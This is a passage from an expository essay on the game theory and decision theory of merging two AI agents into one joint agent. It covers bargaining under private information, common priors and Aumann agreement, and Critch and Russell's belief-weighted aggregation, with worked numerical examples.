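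No bargaining procedure can get around the theorem, because of the revelation principle. Take any procedure and any strategies that are best replies to each other. A coordinator could ask both parties for their values, work out what each would have done in the procedure, and carry out the result. Neither party would gain by lying to the coordinator, because neither could have gained by behaving differently in the original procedure. So if no procedure with honest reports has all three properties, no other procedure has them either. Computing the bargain in secret doesn't help, because secrecy keeps the reports private but doesn't make them honest.

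The standard case, in which both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, shows where the money runs out:

1. Suppose the object always goes to whoever values it more. A buyer with value v then gets it with probability v.
2. Such a buyer could pretend that his value is slightly lower. To prevent this, his expected gain has to rise with his value at a rate equal to his chance of getting the object. It must therefore be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.
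3. By the same reasoning, the seller must also expect an average gain of at least 1/6.
4. Together they need 1/3, but the expected gain from all worthwhile trades is only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best procedure trades only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which yields gains of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6. Just over half of the worthwhile trades take place, but they provide about 84% of the possible gains, because the trades that fail are worth the least. Ana and Ben could similarly expect private information to prevent marginal mergers more often than very profitable ones.

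A simple game achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose a seller who values the item at 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer who values it at 0.5 offers about 0.42. The offer is below the asking price, so they don't trade, even though both would gain at a price of 0.4. Each side moved its price in its own favour, which is usually worth the risk of losing the deal.

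A third party that charges for its services can make things worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-maximizing broker who controls all trade allows it only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which cuts the total gains to half of what is possible. Founders who use a mediator to settle their weights should therefore care about how the mediator earns its money.

The theorem also depends on its assumption about risk. Garratt and Pycia (2014) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that perfect trade can be possible if money matters less to a party the more it has. In a later version, they argue that realistic levels of risk aversion may be enough. Enough risk aversion has a similar effect when the outside options are 40 and 55. If utility is the square root of the amount, Ana still gains by lying. If it is minus one divided by the amount, which makes her more cautious,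 falling from 45 to 40 hurts about one and a half times as much as rising from 50 to 55 helps, and honesty becomes slightly better. According to research surveyed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, the inefficiency also tends to disappear in markets with many buyers and sellers, but that is little help to two founders with nobody else to merge with.

### Shared ownership

The theorem assumes that one side owns the whole object at the start. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies the case where several partners own shares of the object and one of them should buy out the rest. Each partner privately knows what the whole object is worth to them, and the values come independently from the same distribution. Partners with equal shares can always make sure, without outside money, that the object goes to whoever values it most, but this is never possible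 when one partner owns all of it. For two partners whose values are equally likely to be anywhere in a range, it is possible as long as neither owns more than 79%.

Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of a data centre, which could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to each of them. They submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder gets the data centre and pays half of the winning bid to the other owner. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of what the data centre is worth to them. If it is worth 90 to Ana and 48 to Ben, she bids 60, he bids 32, and she pays him 30. Ana ends up with 60, compared with the 45 her half was worth to her, and Ben ends up with 30, compared with the 24 his half was worth to him.

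This works because a partner may end up either buying or selling. A sole owner can only sell, so she always wants to overstate her value, but a half-owner who overstates hers may win the auction and pay too much. The partner who is hardest to satisfy expects, on average, neither to buy nor to sell, so she has no reason to lie in either direction.

The auction treats both partners as owners of equal shares, so in this example it works only if neither owns more than 57.7%. If one partner owns more, that partner must receive side payments before the bidding as compensation. Cramton and colleagues also consider a common clause in partnership agreements, under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. This clause can leave the asset with the partner who values it less, because the partner naming the price usually has a reason not to reveal their true value.

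The result is encouraging for agents that might merge if they have similar claims to something they hold in common, such as a data centre or a region of space that neither has settled. It does not help with the merger in which each side's outside option is 40 or 55. Ana and Ben are equally strong there, but each owns its own assets and wants to overstate their value. Equal strength makes honesty easier only if a party that exaggerates risks having to buy at its own inflated valuation. Real mergers also involve many assets at once. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) begins to extend both models to two agents who negotiate over two assets.

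### Private information and war

A failed bargain does more harm if the alternative is a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever go to war when they could settle on the same terms and both avoid the losses of fighting. In his illustration, two sides can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if both are certain that they will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can give both that much.

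Fearon thinks ignorance alone doesn't explain war, because states could share what they know. They don't because each can get a better deal by misrepresenting its strength or willingness to fight. In his model, one state makes a demand, and the other must give in or fight. The first state often demands enough to run some risk of war.

Ana would do the same if she could make Ben a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose her outside option is 40. If she offers him 55, he always accepts and she gets 45. If she offers him just over 40, there is a 60% chance that he accepts and she gets almost 60. Her expected result is about 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. So she makes the lower offer, and there is a 40% chance that they miss a merger that would have benefited both. Ben can't prevent this by telling her his outside option, because he would claim 55 either way if she believed him.

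Fearon finds the same difficulty before the First World War and the Russo-Japanese War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it would fight. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese announcements about its quality.

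A state can make its claims more credible by doing something a weaker state would find too burdensome, such as mobilizing its troops, but this can increase the risk of war. A delegate could likewise break off talks for a month to show that its principal can manage alone, but both sides would lose a month of the surplus. Private information does not always lead to failure. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

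Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states may be unable to commit to a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. A merger largely removes the commitment problem, as it does the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not help with private information, which the founders must deal with before they merge.

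### Paperclips, staples and drawing lots

Even if the founders know everything about each other's goals and outside options, fixed weights may not give them a merger that both will accept. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail by fighting a destructive war or by converting half of the universe each.

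Suppose a joint agent could reach either the paperclip target with 95% probability or the staple target with 94% probability, and each AI would have a 40% chance of success on its own. With equal weights, paperclips are worth 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 to the joint agent and staples 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47. It therefore makes only paperclips, and the staple AI refuses to merge. If the founders raise the weight for staples to 0.51, the joint agent makes only staples, and the paperclip AI refuses. Weights of about 0.497 for paperclips and 0.503 for staples would leave the joint agent indifferent, but its goal would provide no reason to give both sides a fair chance.

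Tossing a fair coin to decide which target to pursue would give the paperclip AI a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI 47%, so both would prefer it to staying separate. But an agent that maximizes expected utility can't rank the toss above both of its possible results, because the toss is worth the average of the two. Dai concludes that two rational AIs may refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an irrational one. He suggests this calls for a broader definition of rationality.

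A simpler remedy, as in Alexander's example, is to draw the weights by lot before building the joint agent. Both AIs first hand over their resources irreversibly. A random process that neither can predict or influence then gives all the weight to either paperclips or staples. The resulting joint agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer with the winner's utility function. The handover has to come before the draw, because an AI that had already lost would have a strong reason to back out.

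Alternatively, the founders can make the joint goal depend on the coin toss, so that only paperclips count if the coin lands heads and only staples count if it lands tails. A joint agent with this goal abides by the toss without violating the axioms.

Fearon mentions the same solution for states fighting over something indivisible, and notes that Mafia families seem to have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But the parties still have to agree on the odds, which needn't be even as long as each AI gets a better chance than it would have alone. If each AI's chance of winning a war is private information, each has a reason to overstate it, much as Ana and Ben had a reason to claim 55.

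### Coalitions that reject the axioms

Some researchers take up Dai's suggestion and argue that a merged agent need not maximize expected utility at all. Scott Garrabrant calls his alternative geometric rationality. In a simple version, the group multiplies its members' expected utilities, after raising each to the power of that member's weight, where the sum would add them. Suppose the joint agent can reach either target with certainty, and the weights are 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for staples. If it pursues paperclips with probability p, it maximizes

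p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4,

which is highest at p = 0.6. Making only paperclips or only staples scores zero, because one member then has no chance at all. The weights therefore become the odds of a lottery that the group prefers to either certain outcome, and a small change in the chances of success does not make it abandon one side.

This violates the axiom of independence, the condition in Harsanyi's theorem about mixing in a third option. Garrabrant's example is a couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because his preference is stronger. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California. Living there would be much better than Boston for him and about as good for her, so they agree to move there if he gets the job. Because Bob does so well in that more likely case, the chance of California reverses their choice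 between the other two cities, and they agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job.

A common defence of the axiom is that agents who violate it can lose money. Someone could wait until Bob fails to get the job and then sell the couple a change of plan from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant answers that the couple would not buy it, because they still stand by their agreement. Another objection is that Bob could pay Alice to move to Boston, which might leave both better off. If such payments are possible at a fixed exchange rate, a weighted sum is the better rule. Garrabrant's case is strongest when compensation is impractical, as it is for two AIs that each want most of the universe.

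For the paperclip and staple AIs, drawing lots in advance achieves as much as the geometric rule without violating the axioms. The geometric rule is more useful when the founders can't foresee every choice the joint agent will face, because it still gives weight to fairness in situations they never discussed.

Richard Ngo takes the idea further in *Coalitional agency*, which treats an agent's goals as parties that bargain and try to protect themselves. He cites Garrabrant's argument that the outcome of a bargain need not obey the axioms of expected utility, and points to companies and to the United States, whose founding states kept some rights. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* tentatively adds economies as another example. Someone who cares about a possible event may spend money preparing for it, and so have less influence if it doesn't happen. The economy's preferences in that case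 therefore depend on how likely the event was, which violates the axiom of independence.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, by Lee, Kondor and Ngo, represents agents as probability distributions over outcomes and examines when combining them can make every member strictly better off by its own measure. It proves that this is impossible if the group takes a weighted arithmetic average of the distributions, or if there are only two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, a weighted geometric average can make every member strictly better off. The result covers one way of modelling agents and does not establish that advanced AIs would form such coalitions.

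Ngo describes the coalitional view as speculative and vague. He leaves open why a coalition's members, who can change and become much more capable, would keep a burdensome promise that their predecessors made, and this question matters a great deal for mergers. He suggests that an agent might keep its predecessors' promises so that its own successors will keep the ones it makes. A joint agent with fixed weights does not need such loyalty between its founders, because they no longer have any resources to renegotiate with.

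## Finding out whether open agents will come to share beliefs

Even after Ana and Ben agree on how much each of their utilities counts, the joint agent still needs probabilities, and Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone has the same ones. Suppose the founders are considering a new chip design. Ana's delegate thinks it has a 70% chance of working, and Ben's thinks 40%. Disagreements like this can rule out a merger, much as they ruled out a settlement between Fearon's two overconfident states.

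If the delegates disagree because they have seen different evidence, they can show each other what they know. But they may also have started from different priors. Suppose both watch ten prototypes, of which eight work. Ana's delegate started as if it had seen one success and one failure, so it now expects the next prototype to work with probability (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%. Ben's started as if it had seen ten of each, so it expects (8 + 10)/(10 + 20) = 60%. Each can read the other's prior and check the other's arithmetic, and neither finds a mistake.

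More shared data would bring the delegates' estimates closer together. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, both would put the chance of success at about 80%. But many of the questions that matter in a merger, such as whether a particular rival will attack, have no long series of trials behind them. The delegates may also disagree about what the data mean.

Transparency lets agents know each other's priors, but it doesn't make those priors equal. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, draws the same distinction for the standard economic model of agents with different information. Everyone in the model knows everyone's prior, but equal priors are a further assumption.

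### Aumann's agreement theorem

With that further assumption, lasting disagreement becomes difficult. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

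The proof starts from all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open. Ana's probability for the event is the same in each of them, say 70%, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Its average over these situations is therefore also 70%. That average is the probability that the shared prior gives the event, given what is common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to Ben's probability, so it must also be 70%. If they had different priors, the two averages would be different quantities and would not have to match.

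The proof also relies on assumptions that are easy to miss. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman 2014) identifies four things that must be common knowledge among the agents: which prior they share, that each updates on it correctly, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that nobody updates on anything false. Lederman shows that agents with a common prior can disagree openly if any of these assumptions is suitably weakened. Delegates that read each other's code are better placed than people to establish the first two, but reading code does not establish that a delegate's sensors and sources have supplied only true information.

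### Announcing probabilities in turn

Two agents with a common prior can reach agreement just by taking turns announcing their probabilities and updating on what they hear, as long as there are finitely many things each might have learned. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved this in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982).

An example adapted from Aumann's paper shows how this works. A piece of land is equally likely to be type 1, 2, 3 or 4, and only types 1 and 4 contain ore. Ana learns from her survey only which pair the type belongs to, 1 and 2 or 3 and 4. Ben learns from his only whether the land is type 4. Each knows what the other's survey can reveal. The land is in fact type 1.

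1. Ana knows that the type is 1 or 2, so she announces a probability of 1/2 that there is ore. She would have said the same for types 3 and 4, so Ben learns nothing.
2. Ben knows only that the type is not 4, so he announces 1/3. Ana already knew that it was not type 4.
3. Ana announces 1/2 again. If her survey had pointed to types 3 and 4, Ben's announcement would have left only type 3, and she would now have said 0. Ben infers that the type is 1 or 2.
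4. Ben announces 1/2, and they agree.

Ben changes his mind because Ana doesn't change hers. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that reaching agreement can take arbitrarily long, with both agents repeating the same conflicting probabilities many times before they suddenly agree. A few rounds in which the founders' delegates don't change their probabilities therefore don't show that the delegates have different priors.

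Agreement of this kind can take people beyond both of their initial opinions, rather than to a compromise between them. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the tosses, chosen at random, and don't know whether they saw the same one. If both see heads, both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces this, Benjamin moves to about 94%, because she may have seen the other toss.

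Agents can also agree while leaving evidence unused. In another of the review's examples, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private. Both give a probability of 1/6 to having rolled the same number, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's probability. If they showed each other the dice, they would know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, since if the dice were even slightly unfair, Alice's probability would reveal her number. Open delegates still do better to pool their evidence directly when they can. Exchanging probabilities is useful when the evidence is too large to send or one side wants to keep it private.

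### How much communication agreement takes

Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that honest, rational people disagree because reaching agreement would take too long. He found that it takes fewer messages than he had expected. For two agents with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, at most 1/(δε²) messages are enough. To agree within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, for example, they need at most

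1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 messages,

regardless of how much each of them knows.

The reason is that better-informed estimates are more spread out. As long as there is at least a δ chance that the two estimates differ by more than ε, each message raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, that average can't exceed 1, so disagreement this large can last for fewer than 1/(δε²) messages. Each message can be as short as "high", "medium" or "low", compared with what an outsider who had heard only the conversation would think, although this raises the limit by a constant factor.

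Aaronson's guarantee has limits that matter for a joint agent. The 90% in the example is a probability according to the shared prior, so the agents may fail to agree if the true situation is one they both considered very unlikely. Aaronson also calls his procedure for agents with limited computing power impractical. Its running time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion for the target above. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends message bounds like Aaronson's to estimates of several quantities at once.

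Aaronson also sets aside whether the agents' shared estimate is accurate, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists among the questions his work leaves open. Accuracy matters as much as agreement because a joint agent has to act on the estimate. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that announce the action they think best rather than their probabilities. These agents can exchange arbitrarily many bits even on problems that need little communication, and the value of the action they agree on can fall exponentially as the communication a problem needs increases.

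### Whether rational agents should have the same prior

Aaronson concluded that his results shift attention back to where different priors come from. Harsanyi, who proved the theorem about weighted sums, also gave the classic argument that rational agents don't have different priors. He held that people should assign different probabilities only if they have different information, because people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine or the common prior assumption.

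Aumann's 1987 paper defends the assumption of common priors by comparing probabilities with tastes. People ask experts for probabilities, but not for what their own tastes should be, and they criticize each other for wishful thinking. He also thinks economics would lose much of its content without the assumption. In his example of a game where one player wins exactly what the other loses, both players can expect to win 3 if their priors differ.

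Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately from each person's choices. He also argues against the assumption using Aumann's theorem, which implies that people with common priors could never disagree in public, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Aumann had anticipated this objection in 1976 and answered that people may suspect each other of systematic errors. Lederman replies that common priors rule out public disagreement only when combined with his four extra assumptions, which are themselves doubtful.

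Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questions whether a common prior means anything. Models with a common prior begin at a stage where nobody has any evidence yet. If the model only describes what the agents now believe about the world and each other, that stage never happened, and Gul argues that assumptions about it can't be interpreted. If the stage is supposed to be real, he finds the approach distinctively non-Bayesian. In his 1998 reply, which Lederman quotes, Aumann repeated that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, addressed this kind of doubt more directly by characterizing versions of the assumption for situations with no earlier stage.

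Aumann's comparison shows that people can criticize probabilities in a way they can't criticize tastes, but not that only one prior would survive the criticism, which is what the founders need. The common prior assumption is easiest to accept for two delegates that run on the same model and have since read different documents, because that model serves as their common prior. Delegates from different developers have no shared model to start from.

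### Hanson's argument from the origin of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, offers an argument that does not begin by assuming that rational agents must think alike. It asks only that each agent's prior fit its own beliefs about where priors come from. For the chip design, suppose that 70% and 40% are the delegates' priors. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Ana's delegate imagines a standpoint before anyone had a prior, from which it can't tell who will receive which. Hanson calls its probabilities at this standpoint its pre-prior.
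2. Hanson requires that an agent's prior be what its pre-prior yields on learning which priors everybody received. He calls this pre-rationality. So, according to the pre-prior, if Ana's delegate receives 70% and Ben's 40%, the design must have a 70% chance of working.
3. By the same rule, if the delegates receive each other's priors, so that Ana's gets 40%, the design must have a 40% chance.
4. Now suppose Ana's delegate believes that something like a coin toss decided who received which prior. The toss has no connection with chip design, so the chance of success must be the same in both cases.
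5. The two chances are 70% and 40%, so the delegate can't both believe this and be pre-rational.

To keep its prior, Ana's delegate has to believe that it would have received a lower one only if the design had been less likely to work. It must also believe that Ben's prior provides no information about the design beyond what its own prior provides. Hanson's example is two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. They can't attribute this disagreement to different genes, because genetic inheritance works the same way for both and has nothing to do with the size of the universe.

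Aaronson similarly argues that two people had the same prior before whatever first made their priors differ, so they really have a common prior and different experiences.

Hanson's argument is open to several objections. Nobody ever held the earlier standpoint, and an agent has to judge its origins with some prior, which might as well be the one it has. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* takes the argument seriously without finding it clearly right. It describes the requirement as treating the details of one's creation like an update, but an agent might deny that these details are evidence of that kind. Step 3 also assumes that the exchange was possible, which is false if Ana's delegate would not have existed with any other prior.

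Ana's delegate could instead accept the requirement and claim a better origin, for example because its developer corrected its prior against a long forecasting record. Hanson allows this, and it would help the founders, because they can investigate the record together. But two delegates that accept the whole argument may still end up with different priors, because their pre-priors can differ. After revising, one might settle on 60% and the other on 50%, and the same question would arise about the origins of their pre-priors.

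The argument is strongest when the difference is clearly accidental. If two delegates have different priors only because their developers started training from different random numbers, neither has much reason to think its own prior is better.

### Talking without a common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long agreement takes when agents, human or artificial, do not share a prior. His main theorem states that two agents who estimate one quantity will agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of messages of order

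D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states of the world. Unlike Aaronson's bound, this one grows with the complexity of the subject. If thirty yes-or-no facts matter, D is already more than a billion. Nayebi finds that limited computing power and noisy messages add exponential slowdowns.

One step of the proof looks doubtful. It assumes that as long as two agents disagree, some message will let one of them rule out states it had considered possible. But suppose the delegates have the same evidence about the chip design and know each other's priors. Ana's delegate announces 70% and Ben's announces 40%, as both expected. Neither learns anything, so they can repeat these announcements forever and still disagree. Nayebi has since revised and retitled the paper, so later versions may avoid the problem.

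His lower bound is better supported, but it doesn't measure how much extra communication different priors require, because it rests on an example in which the agents share a prior. For two agents and one quantity, the bound is of order log(1/ε) bits and doesn't grow with D.

Disagreement between agents can be limited even when their priors differ. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues against the idea that anything can happen without a common prior. Suppose that, for every state of the world, the prior of Ana's delegate is between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of Ben's. Then after any shared evidence, their odds on any event differ by a factor of at most 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. If Ben's delegate assigns an event a probability of 50%, Ana's assigns it between 40% and 60%.

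### A test by betting

The delegates can find out whether they have a common prior by looking for a bet that both would accept. Suppose Ben pays Ana 45 if the chip design works, and Ana pays Ben 55 if it fails. Ana's delegate gives the design a 70% chance of working, so it values the bet at 0.7 × 45 − 0.3 × 55 = 15. Ben's delegate gives it a 40% chance, so it values the bet at 0.6 × 55 − 0.4 × 45 = 15. Both expect to gain, although the bet only moves money between Ana and Ben.

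Agents with a common prior can't all expect to gain from such a bet whatever evidence they turn out to have. If they did, each one's average gain under the shared prior would be positive, but the gains always add up to zero. From the 1990s onwards, Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg proved versions of the converse. If there are finitely many states and the agents have no common prior, some bet with payoffs that add up to zero looks good to every agent in every state. The proof uses the set of possible priors compatible with each agent's beliefs. If no prior belongs to all the sets, one can separate them geometrically, and the separation gives the bet's payoffs.

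The condition "in every state" matters because a bet can look good to both sides for a while when they have different evidence. Before Ana and Ben discuss the land, a bet that pays her 7 if there is ore and pays him 5 if there isn't is worth 1 to each of them. But Ben would refuse it if he knew the land was type 4, so when he accepts, Ana learns that it isn't. She would then refuse if her survey had pointed to types 3 and 4, so when she still accepts, Ben learns that the type is 1 or 2. The bet is now worth −1 to him, and he withdraws. The bet on the chip design would still look good to both sides however much they talked.

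The test assumes that each unit of the payoff matters as much as the last, or at least that the stakes are small. It also excludes hedging, where someone bets against their own interests as insurance, and it can fail if there are infinitely many states. People who try the test may bluff or refuse to play, but delegates that can read each other's priors can calculate whether a suitable bet exists without placing one.

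If one does, the founders know that further discussion alone may never lead their delegates to agree. Each side also expects to gain 15 from a bet that creates nothing, and may want the merger to honour that expectation. A joint agent with a single probability for the chip design can't value the bet as both founders do, so the founders have to decide how it should handle beliefs they will never share.

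## Building one policy from different beliefs

The obvious way to give a joint agent a single set of beliefs is to average its founders' beliefs. If one delegate gives the chip design a 70% chance and the other gives it 40%, the joint agent could use 55%. Dai showed in 2008 that averaging can be enough to make two AIs refuse to merge. In his example, they find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility to it, and the safe's contents are worth 3 units. Because their priors differ, each AI is 90% sure of a different combination.

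If the two AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is better than 2. A joint agent that averages their priors gives each guess only a 45% chance. Trying one is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the joint agent leaves the safe alone. Trying one combination and keeping the other in reserve doesn't help either, because it loses 0.4 on average. Both AIs foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

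The AIs' different beliefs lead them to refuse only because each counts just its own gains. If they had exactly the same goal and disagreed only about the safe's combination, each would regard the other's try as a wasted dollar. By either AI's estimate, the two tries together would cost 4 and bring in at most 3, so both would welcome a joint agent that left the safe alone.

### Why no average will do

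Economists had found the general problem long before. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, and Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, asked whether Harsanyi's theorem still holds when people disagree about probabilities. They considered a group that assigns one probability to each event, has one utility function, and prefers whatever all its members prefer. If the members differ in both beliefs and goals, the group can meet these conditions only by deferring to a single member, except in special cases.

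The bet on the chip design, which each delegate values at 15, shows the problem. Suppose that placing the bet also costs each delegate 1. Both still want it. But for a joint agent that weights them equally, the payments between them cancel out, and the bet loses 2 units whether or not the chip works. The joint agent therefore rejects the bet whatever probability it assigns to the chip working, including 55%.

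### Spurious unanimity

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, replied that a group should not always follow its members' unanimous preferences. They imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to his own death. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and prefers to fight. If both thought the odds were even, each would expect −2 and prefer not to fight. They agree on the duel only because they want opposite results and hold contradictory beliefs about who will win.

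The term for this, spurious unanimity, comes from Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), written in 1997. Mongin argues that an observer who ranks one option above another on behalf of a group needs a reason to do so, and that everyone's preferring it is not in itself a reason. The members' own reasons could supply one, but not if those reasons contradict each other. He assumes throughout that the members are reflective and can defend their preferences, so he is not calling the duellists foolish.

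Gilboa and his co-authors therefore weaken the unanimity condition so that it covers only options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its utility function is a weighted sum of their utility functions, so averaging is defensible under the weaker condition. The two sets of weights can differ. If Ana's delegate had the better forecasting record, a joint agent could rely mostly on that delegate's beliefs without favouring Ana's interests.

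Even the weaker condition can lead a group to a bad choice. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the problem of "complementary ignorance", where people agree on a probability only because each lacks what the other knows. For example, the two people who each rolled a die in private both put the chance of a match at 1/6, so both would refuse to pay 30 for a ticket that pays 100 if the dice match. The condition then requires the group to refuse as well, even if both rolled a four. Founders can avoid this by pooling their evidence before applying the condition.

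A more serious difficulty is that a joint agent comes into existence only if both founders consent, and they decide by their own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel should not take place. Society can take this view because its authority over the two men doesn't depend on their agreeing with it about the duel. Dai's two AIs, by contrast, would turn down the averaging agent even after somebody explained that their confidence was contradictory, unless the explanation changed their minds.

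### Weights that move

The founders therefore need a policy that looks good to each of them given its own beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out the form that every Pareto-optimal policy of this kind must take. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half of it and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

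An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

No robot with fixed weights would carry it out. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is higher, she always gets everything, and if it is lower, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between an even split and giving everything to one of them, so it could let the colour decide, but the other would still expect no more than 20.

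Critch and Russell derive the rule that does work in three steps:

1. Judge each side's interests by its own beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it maximizes Alice's weight × the utility Alice expects + Bob's weight × the utility Bob expects. This relies on the robot being able to choose between policies by lot. The pairs of expected utilities it can offer then form a region without dents, and each point on the region's outer edge is the best one for some pair of weights.
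2. Treat the weights as probabilities. Imagine a hidden coin toss. On heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. On tails, it works as Bob believes and only his counts. If the chance of heads equals Alice's weight, the best policy in this imaginary problem is also the best policy in step 1.
3. Update on what the robot sees. A robot in the imaginary problem would learn about the coin from its observations. By Bayes' rule, it would multiply the odds of heads by the probability Alice gave to each observation, divided by the probability Bob gave to it.

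At any moment, then, each party's weight is proportional to

starting weight × probability that the party's prior gave to everything observed so far.

Before the robot sees the cake, the weights are 1:1. If the cake is red, they become 1 × 0.9 : 1 × 0.1, or 9:1. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 9 × 30 = 270 to the robot, compared with 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200 for an even split and 30 for giving Bob the whole cake, so Alice gets all of it. If the cake is green, the weights become 1:9 and Bob gets all of it. The robot abandons the even split only when the ratio passes 2:1. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the ratio would reach only 1.5:1, and they would share the cake whatever its color.

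If both parties have the same prior, they assign the same probability to every observation, so the weights never change. Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum is therefore a special case of the theorem. The rule also avoids the earlier impossibility results because it evaluates Alice's utility using Alice's beliefs and Bob's using Bob's, instead of averaging beliefs and utilities separately. A joint agent built this way would use each AI's own beliefs to evaluate that AI's guess at the safe. It would assign each guess an expected value of 2.7 and try both, as the two AIs would have done separately.

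Dai took the safe as further evidence that two rational AIs may have to merge into an irrational one. Critch and Russell's theorem suggests a milder conclusion, because their agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer in the imaginary problem. There, it treats whose goals count as a fact it can learn about from experience, which is a strange belief but doesn't make its choices incoherent.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Critch (2017) explains why the extra 7 units might matter. If two parties can't make a shared AI attractive enough to both, they may each build their own, and if the parties are states, this could lead to an arms race. Parties that would refuse to merge under a policy they each value at 20 might agree to one they each value at 27.

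### Gains that only exist in expectation

However, whatever the colour of the cake, the bet leaves Alice and Bob with a total utility of 30, while an even split would have given them 40. They expect 54 between them only because each expects to win. If their utility scales are comparable, an outsider who wanted the largest total would choose the even split regardless of what they believed about the colour.

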